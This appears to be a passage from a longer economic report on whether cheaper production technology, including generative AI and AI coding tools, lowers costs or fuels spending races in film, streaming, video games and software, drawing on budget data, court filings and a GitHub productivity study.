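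The gap has several less puzzling explanations. Much of the new money came from selling the same film again, first to television and later on video and through streaming. A broadcaster's payment for a film from 1940 enlarges the market without requiring a new film. Bakker also says that studios escalated their marketing, which production spending figures exclude. Some of the savings from cheaper production may have become profit.

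The fall in variety is therefore better evidence of escalation than the rise in spending. It suggests that studios used the larger market to make fewer kinds of film at higher cost, while spending a smaller share of their income on production than before. The arms race limited the number of competitors but did not absorb all the gains.

Bakker dates the rebound in the big studios' dominance to the mid-1970s, well before *Jurassic Park*, so computers did not start it. Digital effects gave studios a new way to use large budgets when large budgets were already an advantage.

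### Streaming companies bid for stars and stories

In the 2010s and early 2020s, streaming companies began spending on series at levels once reserved for films. One episode of *Stranger Things* cost $30 million, according to a 2022 report cited in Lake's *TV and movies are so expensive to produce* (2025). Jennifer Turner, a former Sony television executive, told Lake that the scale of productions and the cost of rights and well-known performers all rose because streaming companies were trying to win subscribers. Apple was losing more than $1 billion a year on its streaming service.

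Spending heavily at a loss to take customers from rivals is closer to a spending race than anything in Bakker's totals. But much of the money did not improve the programmes. Rob Rosenberg, former general counsel of the American network Showtime, said companies in bidding contests had sometimes paid ten times what they needed to. The gain went to whoever owned something scarce, as it did with Chaplin's salary.

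Cheaper effects can do little about such costs. If effects are a fifth of a budget, halving their cost saves a tenth of the budget, and competition for one story or star could easily use up that saving. Kevin Mayer, a former Disney executive, said in June 2025 that traditional film and television was still getting more expensive and that producers "can't really depend on AI too much". Some of the executives' doubts about the tools will soon be out of date, but the argument about rights and performers doesn't depend on how good the tools are.

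Turner also said that streaming companies had shifted their focus from growth to profitability. A company under pressure to make a profit is more likely to keep its savings than one spending heavily to win subscribers. The first large savings from generative AI may therefore arrive when the industry is less inclined to spend them than it was in 2020.

### AI effects and the savings so far

In 2025, Netflix announced that the Argentine science-fiction series *El Eternauta* contained a building collapse made with generative AI. Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, told analysts that conventional effects "wouldn't have been feasible for a show in that budget". He described AI as a way to make films and series "better, not just cheaper".

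On this account, using AI for the building collapse did not lower Netflix's costs. Without AI the series would not have had the sequence, so Netflix avoided no conventional effects bill and no artist lost work. Viewers got a more spectacular programme on a budget that would not otherwise have paid for it.

In an opinion piece for Creative Bloq, Tom May argues that Netflix could have paid for conventional effects and chose not to, since it had just reported quarterly revenue of $11 billion, up 16 per cent. If a collapse scene takes a tenth of the time to make, he adds, nine tenths of the people are no longer needed. He also expects effects to look more alike as studios come to rely on the same models.

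The dispute depends on what Netflix would have done without AI, which cannot be inferred from its revenue. Even a rich company has reason to refuse an expensive shot that would not attract enough extra viewers to cover its cost. But Netflix makes many programmes, and it would have paid for conventional effects in some of the scenes where AI can now replace them. Sarandos' explanation may be right about this building but may not apply to the effects budget as a whole.

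Some other uses of AI have added quality without replacing an existing expense. The makers of *The Brutalist* used it to perfect Adrien Brody's Hungarian accent, as Lake reports, and other productions have used it to make Tom Hanks and Harrison Ford look younger.

AI can save a lot of time on a single task. Japanese animators draw in-between frames to connect the main poses of a movement. At the studio K&K Design, AI has cut a week of this work to four or five hours, according to reports that Davies and colleagues cite. Animators then refine the results. The studio used the time saved to meet tight schedules while maintaining quality. This makes sense in an industry where the average animator works almost 220 hours a month and forecasters expect the workforce to shrink from about 6,000 to 5,600 by 2030.

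The saving on a whole film is much smaller. Davies and colleagues cite an estimate that AI in visual effects shortens production by 10 to 15 per cent. This is a saving in time, which a studio could use for more revisions before the same release date. James Cameron's call to halve the cost of effects-heavy films is a target, and Rosenberg said in mid-2025 that the industry had not yet produced proof that would persuade everyone to adopt the tools.

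Pixar's experience is a reason to treat announced savings with caution. In 2020 one of its engineers, Vaibhav Vavilala, described a machine-learning method that turns low-resolution frames into high-resolution ones. He said such advances could halve the space Pixar needed in its data centre for some stages of production. Three years later *Elemental*, whose main characters are made of fire and water, needed more computing power than any previous Pixar film. SlashFilm's *Elemental Required The Most Computer Power Pixar Has Ever Used* reports that the film used more than 150,000 processor cores, compared with 294 for *Toy Story*. The method may well have reduced the computing needed for each frame. Without it, *Elemental* might have needed even more computing power, or the studio might have chosen a simpler design.

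Pixar released *Toy Story 5* in 2026. In VFX Voice's *Toy Story 5 Embraces the Progression of Time and Technology*, director Andrew Stanton calls the film "a real marker of time and of the progression of technology." The toys look much as they did in 1995, but the world around them is far more elaborate.

For effects artists, the most optimistic figure in Davies and colleagues' report is a market forecast that the global effects industry will grow from $10.8 billion in 2023 to $25 billion in 2030. They expect more ambitious productions to create work even as each effect takes fewer hours. But if spending rises 2.3-fold, the number of jobs will grow only if the labour needed per dollar of effects falls by less than 57 per cent. If a tool cut all effects work as sharply as AI has cut in-between drawing at K&K, the fall would be well over 57 per cent, and employment would shrink even if the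 spending forecast proved correct.

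## Video game budgets, 1990–2026

Video games are made with many of the same tools as computer-generated film effects, but game budgets have risen much faster than film budgets. Adjusted for inflation, a top game cost about $2 million to make in 1995 and at least $120 million in 2015. The list price of a new game hardly changed in real terms over roughly the same period.

### What a big game costs

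Publishers usually keep their budgets private, so the best figures come from industry contacts, regulators and court cases. The game designer Raph Koster has assembled the longest series. His *Some current game economics* (2017) estimated the cost of a top game at five-year intervals from 1995 to 2015, in constant dollars and excluding marketing. Readers doubted the figures, so he collected the development costs of more than 250 games. In *The cost of games*, he found that the biggest console and PC games had become about ten times as expensive every ten years. His data overrepresent expensive games, which are more likely to make the news, and he warns that the typical game's cost has grown more slowly.

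The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined game budgets when it reviewed Microsoft's proposed purchase of Activision, the publisher of *Call of Duty*. Its *Microsoft Activision Final Report* (2023) cites a 2021 industry study of "AAA" games, the industry's most expensive releases. According to the study, most had cost $50–150 million to develop five years earlier, and publishers were now approving $200 million or more for games due in 2024 or 2025. One publisher told the CMA that development costs for one of its major franchises had reached $660 million.

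Two unrelated court cases revealed exact spending figures for some games. A Sony filing was so poorly redacted that reporters could read the budgets of two PlayStation games, according to Axios' *PlayStation games cost as much as movie blockbusters to make* (2023). In the other case, Activision disclosed what it had spent on three *Call of Duty* games, according to Game File's *Call of Duty's massive development budgets revealed* (2025). Activision's totals include years of updates after release, so they are not directly comparable with Sony's.

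The figures for the newest games are less certain. Palumbo's *AAA Game Budgets Now Surpass 300 Million, Says Schreier* reports what developers in the United States and Canada told the Bloomberg journalist Jason Schreier. TechSpot's *Gears of War* (2026) relies on Schreier and an unnamed source for the cost of Xbox's latest *Gears of War*. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *The CEO behind Grand Theft Auto VI doesn't play video games* (2026) gives analysts' estimates for *Grand Theft Auto VI*, but the game's publisher, Take-Two, would not confirm them.

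| Game | Year | Development cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top game | 1995 | $2m | Koster's estimate, constant dollars |
| Top game | 2000 | $4m | Koster's estimate, constant dollars |
| Top game | 2005 | $12m | Koster's estimate, constant dollars |
| Top game | 2010 | $40m | Koster's estimate, constant dollars |
| Top game | 2015 | $120m or more | Koster's estimate, constant dollars |
| *Call of Duty: Black Ops III* | 2015 | over $450m | Court filing, includes updates |
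| *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare* | 2019 | over $640m | Court filing, includes updates |
| *The Last of Us Part II* | 2020 | $220m | Court filing |
| *Call of Duty: Black Ops Cold War* | 2020 | over $700m | Court filing, includes updates |
| *Horizon Forbidden West* | 2022 | $212m | Court filing |
| *Marvel's Spider-Man 2* | 2023 | $315m | Press report |
| Large North American game | about 2025 | $300m or more | Schreier's contacts |
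| *Gears of War: E-Day* | 2026 | $500m or more | Unnamed sources |
| *Grand Theft Auto VI* | 2026 | $1–1.5bn | Analysts' estimate |

If costs had kept growing tenfold a decade, a top game would have cost about $1.2 billion by 2025. *Grand Theft Auto VI* is near that figure, but most large games are far below it. Cost growth seems to have slowed after 2015 except in a few giant franchises.

According to a Taiwanese summary (何, 2026, *遊戲開發成本飆破十億美元 AI救星與玩家抗拒拉鋸*), Bloomberg reported in October 2026 that development costs at two major publishers had risen by 360 to 449 per cent since 2012, or roughly fivefold. This increase alone doesn't establish a quality race, because a growing publisher will spend more anyway. Take-Two's revenue also grew about fivefold between 2011 and 2025.

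The *Call of Duty* figures are more informative because the filing also gives sales. Activision spent about $10 on development per copy sold by the time of the filing for *Black Ops III*, $16 for *Modern Warfare* and $23 for *Black Ops Cold War*. The oldest game had been on sale five years longer than the newest, and players also spend money inside these games, so the true rise relative to revenue is smaller. But total development spending rose by more than half from *Black Ops III* to *Black Ops Cold War*, which is hard to explain by a larger audience because *Cold War* had sold 13 million fewer copies.

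### Cheaper pixels, more expensive characters

A game engine is ready-made software for jobs that most games need, such as drawing scenes and simulating movement. Unreal Engine 3 and Unity appeared around 2004 and 2005 and spared studios from writing all this software themselves. Slides by Koster (2018) put the cost of Unreal Engine 3 at $30 million, about two and a half times his figure for a whole game in 2005.

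Koster (2005), in *Moore's Wall*, uses the space a game takes up on disk as a rough measure of its content. He calculated that budgets had risen 22-fold after inflation over the previous 12 years, while the data in a game had risen between 40- and 150-fold, so a dollar bought up to six times as much data as before. Then the cost per megabyte stopped falling, just as new game engines arrived. Koster suspects that the engines held back cheaper methods, such as generating landscapes by algorithm, because the engines' designers assumed that people would make the content by hand, but he acknowledges that the cost per megabyte might have risen without the engines.

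Disk space is a poor stand-in for a fixed task, though, as one of Koster's own examples shows. A game character took an artist ten working days in 1997 and 35 days ten years later, and the estimate for one made around 2018 was 100 days. The 1997 character had a single surface image of 256 × 256 pixels, while the 2018 one had several of 4,096 × 4,096, each with 256 times as many pixels. Even if we count only one of those images, the artist produced about 26 times as many pixels per day. Software fills in many of those pixels, so this overstates the gain in the artist's own productivity, but a character of the 1997 standard had surely become much quicker to make.

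Game artists came to spend ten times as long on each character despite better tools, whereas Blinn's law would predict that the time stayed about the same.

*Grand Theft Auto V* had 55,000 animations and *Grand Theft Auto VI* has 600,000, according to Engadget's *The wildest video game budgets can't hold a candle to GTA 6*. Bloomberg put the fifth game's budget at about $138 million, or $2,500 per animation. The analysts' budget range for the sixth works out at $1,700 to $2,500 per animation, before adjusting for 13 years of inflation. Animations are only one part of a game, but Rockstar, the studio that makes the series, seems to have spent most of the extra money on making a bigger game rather than on paying more to make one of the same size.

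### People, months and pay

Salaries and overhead make up most of a game's budget, so a rough formula works well:

budget = people × months × monthly cost per person.

*The Last of Us Part II* took 70 months and had about 200 full-time staff at its peak, according to GamesRadar+'s *PlayStation accidentally reveals $200m+ development costs for Horizon Forbidden West*. The studio's own staff therefore worked at most 14,000 person-months, which puts the $220 million budget at about $15,700 or more per person-month. If the team averaged 150 people, the cost was about $21,000 per person-month. Some of the budget will also have gone to outside contractors.

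These amounts are close to the going rate. In *Why So Many Video Games Cost So Much to Make*, Schreier (2025) attributes high budgets to long schedules and large teams. A repost of the same newsletter puts the cost of each employee in an expensive city like Los Angeles at $15,000 to $20,000 a month, including pay, benefits and overhead.

The producer Jeff Pobst budgeted $10,000 per person per month at the publisher Sierra in 2000, he told GamesIndustry.biz in *Rising game dev costs put squeeze on mid-tier studios*. Koster's $4 million game from that year cost about $2.8 million in 2000 dollars. At Pobst's rate, that would have paid for 280 person-months, or 14 people for 20 months.

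| | Top game, 2000 | *The Last of Us Part II*, 2020 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $2.8m | $220m | 79 |
| Person-months | 280 | 14,000 | 50 |
| Cost per person-month | $10,000 | $15,700 | 1.6 |

American consumer prices rose by about half over those 20 years, so a month of work cost only slightly more in real terms. Almost all of the real increase in budget came from using more people for longer. Even if the true monthly cost was $21,000, the 2020 game took more than 37 times as much work.

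Since 2015, higher costs per person appear to explain about half or more of the rise in top game budgets, a change from earlier years. Many studios were still budgeting about $10,000 per person per month in 2017, although Pobst and another veteran thought that was too low. If the figure has since risen to between $15,000 and $20,000, it has gone up by 50 to 100 per cent. A top budget rose from $120 million in 2015 to $300 million in 2025, so on those numbers the amount of work in a game grew by only 25 to 67 per cent. Part of the increase in cost per person is ordinary inflation. Shawn Layden, who used to run PlayStation's studios, also blames technology giants from outside the industry for pushing up pay, according to PlayGround.ru's *Бывший глава PlayStation обвинил непрофильные IT-гиганты в раздувании зарплат*. A studio that has to match pay in faster-growing businesses is suffering from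 cost disease, which raises its costs regardless of how much its rivals spend.

Extra work does not always make a game better. Schreier describes a developer who spent half of each day watching Netflix because work was slow, and another who could not start because the game's tools weren't ready. On one project, the team had to drop what it was doing after the creative director spent a weekend playing Nintendo's acclaimed *Breath of the Wild* and came back with new ideas. This is only an anecdote, but it is an unusually direct case of a studio spending more because of a rival's game.

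The CMA found more evidence of rivalry at the top of the market. One company told it that experienced publishers such as Electronic Arts already had good reason to match *Call of Duty* and had failed. Activision had more than 3,000 of its roughly 9,000 employees working on the series and said it needed "almost 1.5 lead studios" for each yearly release because there was so much content to make. According to the industry study in the CMA's report, budgets are rising because of pay and shortages of skilled staff, but also because players expect more content at launch and afterwards.

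### Why the list price stayed put

In October 1995 an American mail-order firm advertised PC games at $25 to $50. PC Gamer's *How much should games cost?* converts this to $40 to $80 in the dollars of about two decades later, when new games cost about the same as in 1995 after inflation. Over a longer period, games in the *Legend of Zelda* series became cheaper in real terms. The original sold for $49.99 in the 1980s and *Breath of the Wild* for $59.99 in 2017, which Apricitas' *Video Games, Price Architecture, and the Zero Marginal Cost Revolution* puts at little more than half the original price after inflation. The newer game takes up more than 100,000 times as much storage space.

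*Grand Theft Auto VI* went on sale in November 2026 from $80, with no physical copy. Players complained, but many ordinary PC games cost $50 in 1995, which is more than $80 in today's money. Analysts estimate that *Grand Theft Auto VI* cost more to make than any other game, yet its starting price is lower in real terms than theirs was. The head of the studio behind the game *Wardogs* thinks Take-Two missed a chance to raise prices across the industry (GamesRadar+, *Wardogs boss says "games need to cost more"*).

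The most profitable price for a game depends on its marginal cost, which has fallen sharply. Each cartridge required chips, assembly and shipping, while a download costs the publisher almost nothing. The fall in real prices since the 1980s therefore fits ordinary pricing theory, even though budgets were rising. The average player also pays less than the list price, because of discounts, bundles and free-to-play games.

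Players clearly get more content, but it is harder to say how much more they enjoy games, because sharper textures are not worth much to someone who wanted a new kind of game. Koster complained in his 2005 slides that the elements of play had not become much more complex and that new technology had mostly gone into presentation.

### Six million copies to break even

A publisher that sells a $70 game through an online shop usually keeps about $49, because the shop takes 30 per cent. The Nerd Stash quotes Schreier's calculation that a $300 million game has to sell more than 6 million copies to recover its budget ($300 million ÷ $49 ≈ 6.1 million). The same method gives the other rows below, except that Xbox is assumed to keep the full price of its own game.

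| Game | Development cost | Received per copy | Copies to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large North American game | $300m | $49 | 6.1m |
| *Gears of War: E-Day* | $500m | $70 | 7.1m |
| *Grand Theft Auto VI*, low estimate | $1bn | $56 | 17.9m |
| *Grand Theft Auto VI*, high estimate | $1.5bn | $56 | 26.8m |

These are minimums because they leave out marketing, which Koster estimates adds another 75 to 100 per cent of a big game's development cost. Including it would raise the figure in the first row to between 10.7 and 12.2 million copies.

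Some games easily sell enough to cover such costs. The market researcher Sensor Tower counted 17 million pre-orders for *Grand Theft Auto VI*, worth about $950 million to Take-Two at $56 each, so the game had nearly covered the low estimate of its cost before release. The previous game in the series has sold more than 215 million copies. Sony had sold 8.4 million copies of *Horizon Forbidden West* and 10 million of *The Last of Us Part II* by the time their budgets leaked, and an analyst put Sony's profit at close to $300 million on each.

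*Gears of War: E-Day* has done much worse, selling just over 400,000 copies in about three weeks despite good reviews. Another 1.7 million people played it through Xbox's subscription service, and TechSpot puts early revenue at about $37 million. The game may have helped Xbox keep subscribers, which sales figures don't measure. Its reported budget may also include software that the studio builds for the rest of Xbox.

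Lower development costs would reduce the sales needed to break even. If better tools cut the cost of a $300 million game by a quarter, it would break even at 4.6 million copies instead of 6.1 million. The publisher could then approve a riskier idea, or put the $75 million back into the game and again need to sell 6.1 million copies.

### Fewer big games, fewer jobs

Layden said in 2020 that costs were rising too fast for the size of the market, and he has called for shorter big-budget games. Koster had similarly argued that studios could afford to charge less for more content while the audience kept growing, but that in rich countries more than half the population already played games. By 2026 the warnings were much starker. The newsletter writer Brown (2026) declared in *#400* that Western AAA development was dying. Takahashi (2026) reports in *Ex PlayStation, Xbox/Sega, and Nintendo leaders*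 that Layden and other former heads of console businesses blamed consolidation for a loss of originality.

Bloomberg reports that studios have laid off tens of thousands of developers in the past five years. In October 2026 Electronic Arts closed BioWare, the studio behind the *Mass Effect* series. Two likely reasons were the debt that Electronic Arts took on under its new owners and the cost of making big games in North America. Bloomberg's Jason Schreier says publishers are moving work to cheaper countries and backing only their largest franchises.

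Game budgets can rise while employment falls. A publisher can employ as many developers on ten $200 million games as on twenty $100 million games. If it doubles the budget per game but approves eight games instead of twenty, a fifth of the jobs disappear, and more if higher pay accounts for some of the increase. Sony's output shows how far the number of games can fall. Bloomberg reported that the PlayStation 5 received fewer exclusive games in six years than the first PlayStation did in six weeks.

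This is roughly what Sutton's theory predicts for a market where only heavy spenders can compete at the top and sales growth has slowed. Weaker firms drop out, and the remaining ones keep spending. Layoffs and closures are therefore not proof that the race is over. Better evidence of that would be large budgets that no longer attract buyers. *Gears of War* is one such case, and *Marvel's Wolverine* may be another. It reportedly cost $300 million and got lukewarm reviews because it played like older games. But the pre-orders for *Grand Theft Auto VI* suggest that enormous budgets still pay off for the most popular series. Most publishers have no series with 215 million buyers, so they can't copy that approach.

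### More small games than anyone can play

Publishers released about 19,000 console and PC games in 2023, up from just under 2,000 in 2014, according to figures from the consultancy Bain cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez. About 1,500 multiplayer games appeared in 2022 on Steam, the largest shop for PC games. Microsoft and Activision told the CMA that engines and other ready-made tools had made it easier to enter the market. The CMA accepted that games such as *Fortnite* had succeeded with fairly low development costs, but found significant barriers to making anything like *Call of Duty*.

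Microsoft also told the CMA that the ten largest publishers' share of the market had fallen from 90 per cent in 2002 to 57 per cent in 2021. Microsoft had an interest in showing that entry was easy, and its revenue figures imply a larger market in 2021 than the $219 billion that Quiroz-Gutierrez gives for 2024. A decline is still plausible, since Wccftech reports in a headline that 56 per cent of PC gaming revenue now goes to games outside the top 20.

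Engines therefore seem to have let thousands of small teams make games that would once have needed a publisher, and let the largest studios make more elaborate games. Koster found that a $5 million mobile game and a $100 million console game had cost almost the same per megabyte. The mobile game cost less mainly because its studio had chosen to make a smaller game.

*Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, a 2025 role-playing game from a small French studio, is the best-known recent example of a game with a modest budget competing with the most expensive ones. Most small games do not compete at that level. In GamesRadar+'s *most players have no idea how much games cost to make*, developers call hits like the card game *Balatro* exceptions and say that even small games cost more than players think. David Gaider, whose studio launched a game after its crowdfunding campaign failed, says crowdfunding raises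 only a small part of a game's real budget. Koster believes that the vast majority of games made with almost no money lose what their makers put in.

Cheap production can also start a spending race in marketing. Mobile games often cost little to make, but the market is so crowded that experienced companies set aside three to ten times the development budget for marketing. If development became a quarter cheaper, a company that spends $1 million on development and $5 million on advertising would save $250,000, or about 4 per cent of its total costs. If its rivals save the same amount and they all spend it on advertising, the savings go to the companies that sell the adverts.

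### What studios want from AI

Many large game companies are trying to use AI to reduce development costs, according to Palumbo. Xbox's chief executive has hinted that AI could solve the industry's problems (Gach, 2026, *Xbox CEO Hints That The Solution To An Imploding Video Game Industry Is AI*). Others in the industry talk more about making better games. Tim Sweeney, who runs the company that makes Unreal, predicts a "new golden age" in which studios can make games that used to be too expensive. Nintendo's Shigeru Miyamoto thinks AI can take over tedious tasks and leave people free to be inventive. The former head of *Grand Theft Auto IV* hopes for new kinds of play (Collins, 2026, *My firm is more interested in what AI can do*).

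Denis Dyack, a veteran designer who now runs a small studio, goes further and says that people who expect AI to save money are almost always wrong. He thinks AI makes developers more productive, but that a studio that uses a lot of it needs more people and more time, which would be an extreme case of a quality race. His claim is too strong as a general rule, because a studio that wants the same game as before can use faster tools to finish it with fewer people. But it fits what happened to character art after 1997 quite well.

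These are mostly statements of hope or intent. The clearest number comes from research cited in 何's summary, which found that AI lets developers build a "vertical slice", a short, polished sample of a planned game, four times as fast. If 30 people would normally spend six months on one, at $15,000 a month each, the slice would cost $2.7 million and AI would save about $2 million, less than 1 per cent of the budget of a $300 million game. The studio might do better to spend the same six months building four samples and choosing the best, which would save nothing but could prevent a very expensive mistake.

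A shorter schedule would be worth much more. In a 2026 video, Schreier gives the example of 400 people working for five years at $15,000 a month each, which comes to $360 million. Finishing a year earlier with the same team would save $72 million, and the game would be less likely to look dated on release. Keeping the five years and cutting the team to 320 would save the same amount but eliminate 80 jobs. A publisher that is short of money, as many now are, has more reason to save in one of these ways than it did when revenue was growing quickly.

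Developers are often reluctant to use generative AI. Wood (2026) gathered the views of more than 30 people whose credits include *Uncharted*, *Dragon Age* and *Marvel Rivals* in *Why so many game developers don't want to use generative AI*. They are not a representative sample, but studios depend on experienced staff like them, and forcing them to use a tool they dislike is unlikely to produce the full saving.

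Players are a bigger obstacle. Many want studios to disclose any use of AI. *Clair Obscur* lost a game-of-the-year award because its makers had briefly used AI-generated material, and *Palworld*'s developer received death threats over suspected use. The anger may not have reduced either game's sales much. But if enough buyers see human-made art as part of a game's quality, replacing artists with AI makes the game worse to them, however good the images look. Using AI for code and testing is safer because players rarely see that work, and they wouldn't know whether the savings had gone into the game.

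## Software before and after AI coding tools, 1970–2026

Programmers had labour-saving tools long before AI. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) wrote that most observers credited high-level programming languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. These languages let programmers write a formula much as it appears in a textbook, without telling the processor where to put each number. Systems such as Unix then gave programmers shared libraries of ready-made code, and Brooks thought these had multiplied productivity again.

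Almost all the cost of a program is in making the first copy. Programs got much bigger over time, but packaged software also got much cheaper, unlike films and games, where savings went into bigger productions at similar prices. AI coding tools have since produced a far larger jump in the amount of code, but most of the extra code has not led to more finished software.

### More programmers and cheaper packages

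Beckhusen (2016), in *Occupations in Information Technology*, used census data to count Americans in computer occupations.

| Year | Workers in computer occupations | Share of the labour force |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 450,000 | 0.6% |
| 1980 | 781,000 | 0.8% |
| 1990 | 1.5 million | 1.2% |
| 2000 | 3.4 million | 2.5% |
| 2014 | 4.6 million | 2.9% |

These figures include managers and support staff, and only about 35 per cent of the total in 2014 were programmers or software developers. Better tools clearly did not shrink the occupation, but its growth can be explained without a quality race. Annual sales of personal computers rose from about 40,000 in 1976 to nearly 20 million in 1990, so the market for software grew much faster than the workforce.

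The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis divides software into standard packages, custom programs that an outside firm writes for one customer, and programs that a business writes for itself. The table uses the bureau's price index for software investment, which sets 2017 at 100 and is not adjusted for general inflation.

| Type of software | 1985 | 1993 | Latest | Change since 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
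| Packaged | 756 | 291 | 91 (2024) | −88% |
| Custom | 110 | 109 | 89 (2024) | −19% |
| In-house | 110 | 109 | 90 (2023) | −18% |

The price of packaged software fell by about 11 per cent a year between 1985 and 1993. The decline then slowed, totalling only 3 per cent from 2020 to 2024, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis. The index is meant to adjust for quality, so some of the fall may reflect better programs rather than lower price tags.

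The flat prices for custom and in-house software are weak evidence about productivity. Businesses don't sell the programs they write for themselves, so statisticians estimate the price largely from programmers' pay, with an adjustment for productivity. Even the price series for packaged software is uncertain. It fell by 84 per cent between 1987 and 2017, while the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Sectoral Output Price Deflator for Information*, which covers software publishers, fell by 68 per cent.

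### Programs that outgrow their computers

Around 1970 a text editor could run in 8,000 bytes of memory. In 1995 the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth complained in *A Plea for Lean Software* that editors now needed a hundred times as much. The power of Intel's main line of processors had grown 335-fold between 1978 and 1993, yet Wirth thought programs had become no faster. His article includes the rule now known as Wirth's law, which he credited to Reiser: "Software is getting slower more rapidly than hardware becomes faster."

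A milder version holds that software slows down as fast as hardware speeds up. If so, a program on a 1993 processor would do 335 times as much computing as its 1978 predecessor and keep the user waiting just as long. This resembles Blinn's law for film rendering, except that film-makers wanted the extra computing, while Wirth thought much of it was pointless in software. Wirth admitted that rules this general can't be proved or refuted.

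A program may contain extra code because users want what it does, because nobody took the time to remove it, or because rival programs have the same feature. These cases differ in what would happen if a vendor dropped the feature. If users would miss it even after every rival had dropped it too, the feature is useful. If nobody would notice, it is waste. If customers would leave a vendor that was the only one to drop it, but wouldn't mind if every vendor did, it is competitive matching.

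Wirth mostly blamed waste. In his account, engineers in a hurry patched their programs with quick additions instead of redesigning them. But he also described something close to a quality race. Vendors measured a system's power by its number of features, so every new release had to add some, and each customer paid for all of them but used only a few.

To show that software could be smaller, Wirth and Jürg Gutknecht built the Oberon system in three years. Its core took up less than 200 kilobytes, including a text editor and a compiler, the program that translates code for the processor. However, the basic system displayed only text. Wirth called icons and similar details "cute but not essential", though most computer buyers have evidently disagreed. Oberon was also free, so its makers didn't have to compete for customers.

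Brooks thought the pressure for new functions came mainly from people who liked a program and found new uses for it, which would make much of the growth useful. Neither Brooks nor Wirth measured how much of the growth was useful, wasted or driven by competition, so Wirth's law is only weak evidence for a quality arms race.

### Seventeen times the code, 30 per cent more releases

The best evidence on AI comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which tracks AI's effects from the first line of code to the finished program. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They used Microsoft's records and traces of AI use in public projects to work out when each developer started using an AI tool.

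AI coding tools came in three generations. Autocomplete, from 2022, suggests code as the programmer types. Supervised agents such as Claude Code, from early 2025, write and edit code while the programmer watches. Autonomous agents, from May 2025, take a task and return a finished set of changes.

Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a similar developer who had been active on the same date one year earlier. They avoided comparisons within the same year because many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately. They compared each person's weekly output with that person's average before the adoption date.

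The table gives the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request is a request for colleagues to review changes and merge them into the project, and a release is a version published for users.

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
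| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | +30% |

Commits rose by about 40 per cent with autocomplete, 140 per cent once supervised agents were added and 180 per cent once autonomous agents were added too. The 30 per cent rise in releases leaves out autonomous agents, which cannot publish releases. Leaving them out of the commit figure too, commits rose by about 145 per cent, still far more than releases.

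People might adopt a new tool when they are about to get busy, which would make any tool appear to raise output. Demirer and colleagues checked this by running the same analysis on two products without AI. Subscribing to GitHub's paid service had no lasting effect on commits. Adopting Docker, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run, was associated with a lasting 23 per cent rise in commits, some of which Docker may have caused. At every stage from lines of code to releases, these two products had much smaller effects than the AI tools did.

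The percentages also overstate the growth in total output, because they give every developer equal weight. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55 per cent but total output rises by only 11 per cent. Supervised agents raised commits by 217 per cent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 per cent among the most active.

The release figures are based on a smaller group because most developers had published nothing in the weeks before adoption. Claude Code users published 29 per cent more releases, while the estimated changes for users of GitHub's supervised agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero.

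More software did reach the app stores. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month before 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. But on Apple's, Google's and Chrome's stores, each month's new apps combined drew no more ratings or downloads in their first three months than earlier months' new apps had.

Demirer and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that the extra apps do not give people a better match for their tastes. They base this on the growing share of apps that find almost no users. On Apple's store, the share with at least ten ratings after three months fell from about 21 to 14 per cent. But if the number of new apps doubled while this share fell by a third, about a third more apps reached ten ratings.

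### Why faster coding gets stuck

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human work. Someone has to assemble the code, review it and decide when a version is ready. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by *G*, and people do the same amount of work at the next stage, output there grows by a factor of

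[*θ* × *G*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1) / *σ*.

Here *θ* is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when the previous stage delivers 1 per cent more. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how well extra code can make up for a shortage of human work. If *σ* is zero, the two are needed in fixed proportions, so extra code adds no output. If *σ* is one or more, unlimited code would allow unlimited output.

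Demirer and colleagues chose the values that best fitted the autocomplete results, which were about 0.75 for *θ* and 0.25 for *σ*. That makes *ρ* equal to −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the model predicts that the number of files changed grows by a factor of

(0.75 × 3.28^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3) = 1.54.

Repeating the calculation for each later stage gives increases of 30 per cent in commits (the actual figure was 36 per cent), 19 per cent in pull requests (actual 11), 13 per cent in projects (actual 14) and 9 per cent in releases (actual 10). By the same calculation, even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 9.4 per cent, compared with 9.1 per cent for autocomplete.

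Brooks made a simpler version of this argument. Eliminating one kind of work can raise productivity tenfold only if that work takes up at least nine tenths of the total effort. He believed that the hard part of software was specifying, designing and testing the ideas behind a program, and that no tool would remove it. In *Against essential and accidental complexity*, Luu disputes this, and reads Brooks as saying that at least half of the complexity comes from this hard part, which would limit any further productivity gain to a doubling.

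Such limits last only as long as the tools can't do the remaining work. Supervised agents raised releases by 20 per cent, about twice what the model predicts for a tool that only writes code, so they probably help with later stages too. The estimated elasticity reflects work with autocomplete in 2022 and may not hold for newer agents.

The model also assumes that people do not move to the stage where work is piling up. Demirer recommends moving them there, Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity*. Companies could make coding teams smaller and put more effort into merging, releasing and maintaining software, or keep all their developers and take on more projects.

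A more serious problem for the bottleneck explanation is that release counts don't measure what each release contains. Suppose a team publishes one version a month, and AI lets it include 20 improvements in each instead of 10. The number of releases would stay the same, and under the model a human bottleneck would account for the whole missing gain. In the GitHub data, commits grew 2.8-fold and releases 1.3-fold, so a typical release may now contain about twice as many commits as before. A quality race would therefore also produce the gap between code and releases.

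### One company doubles its output

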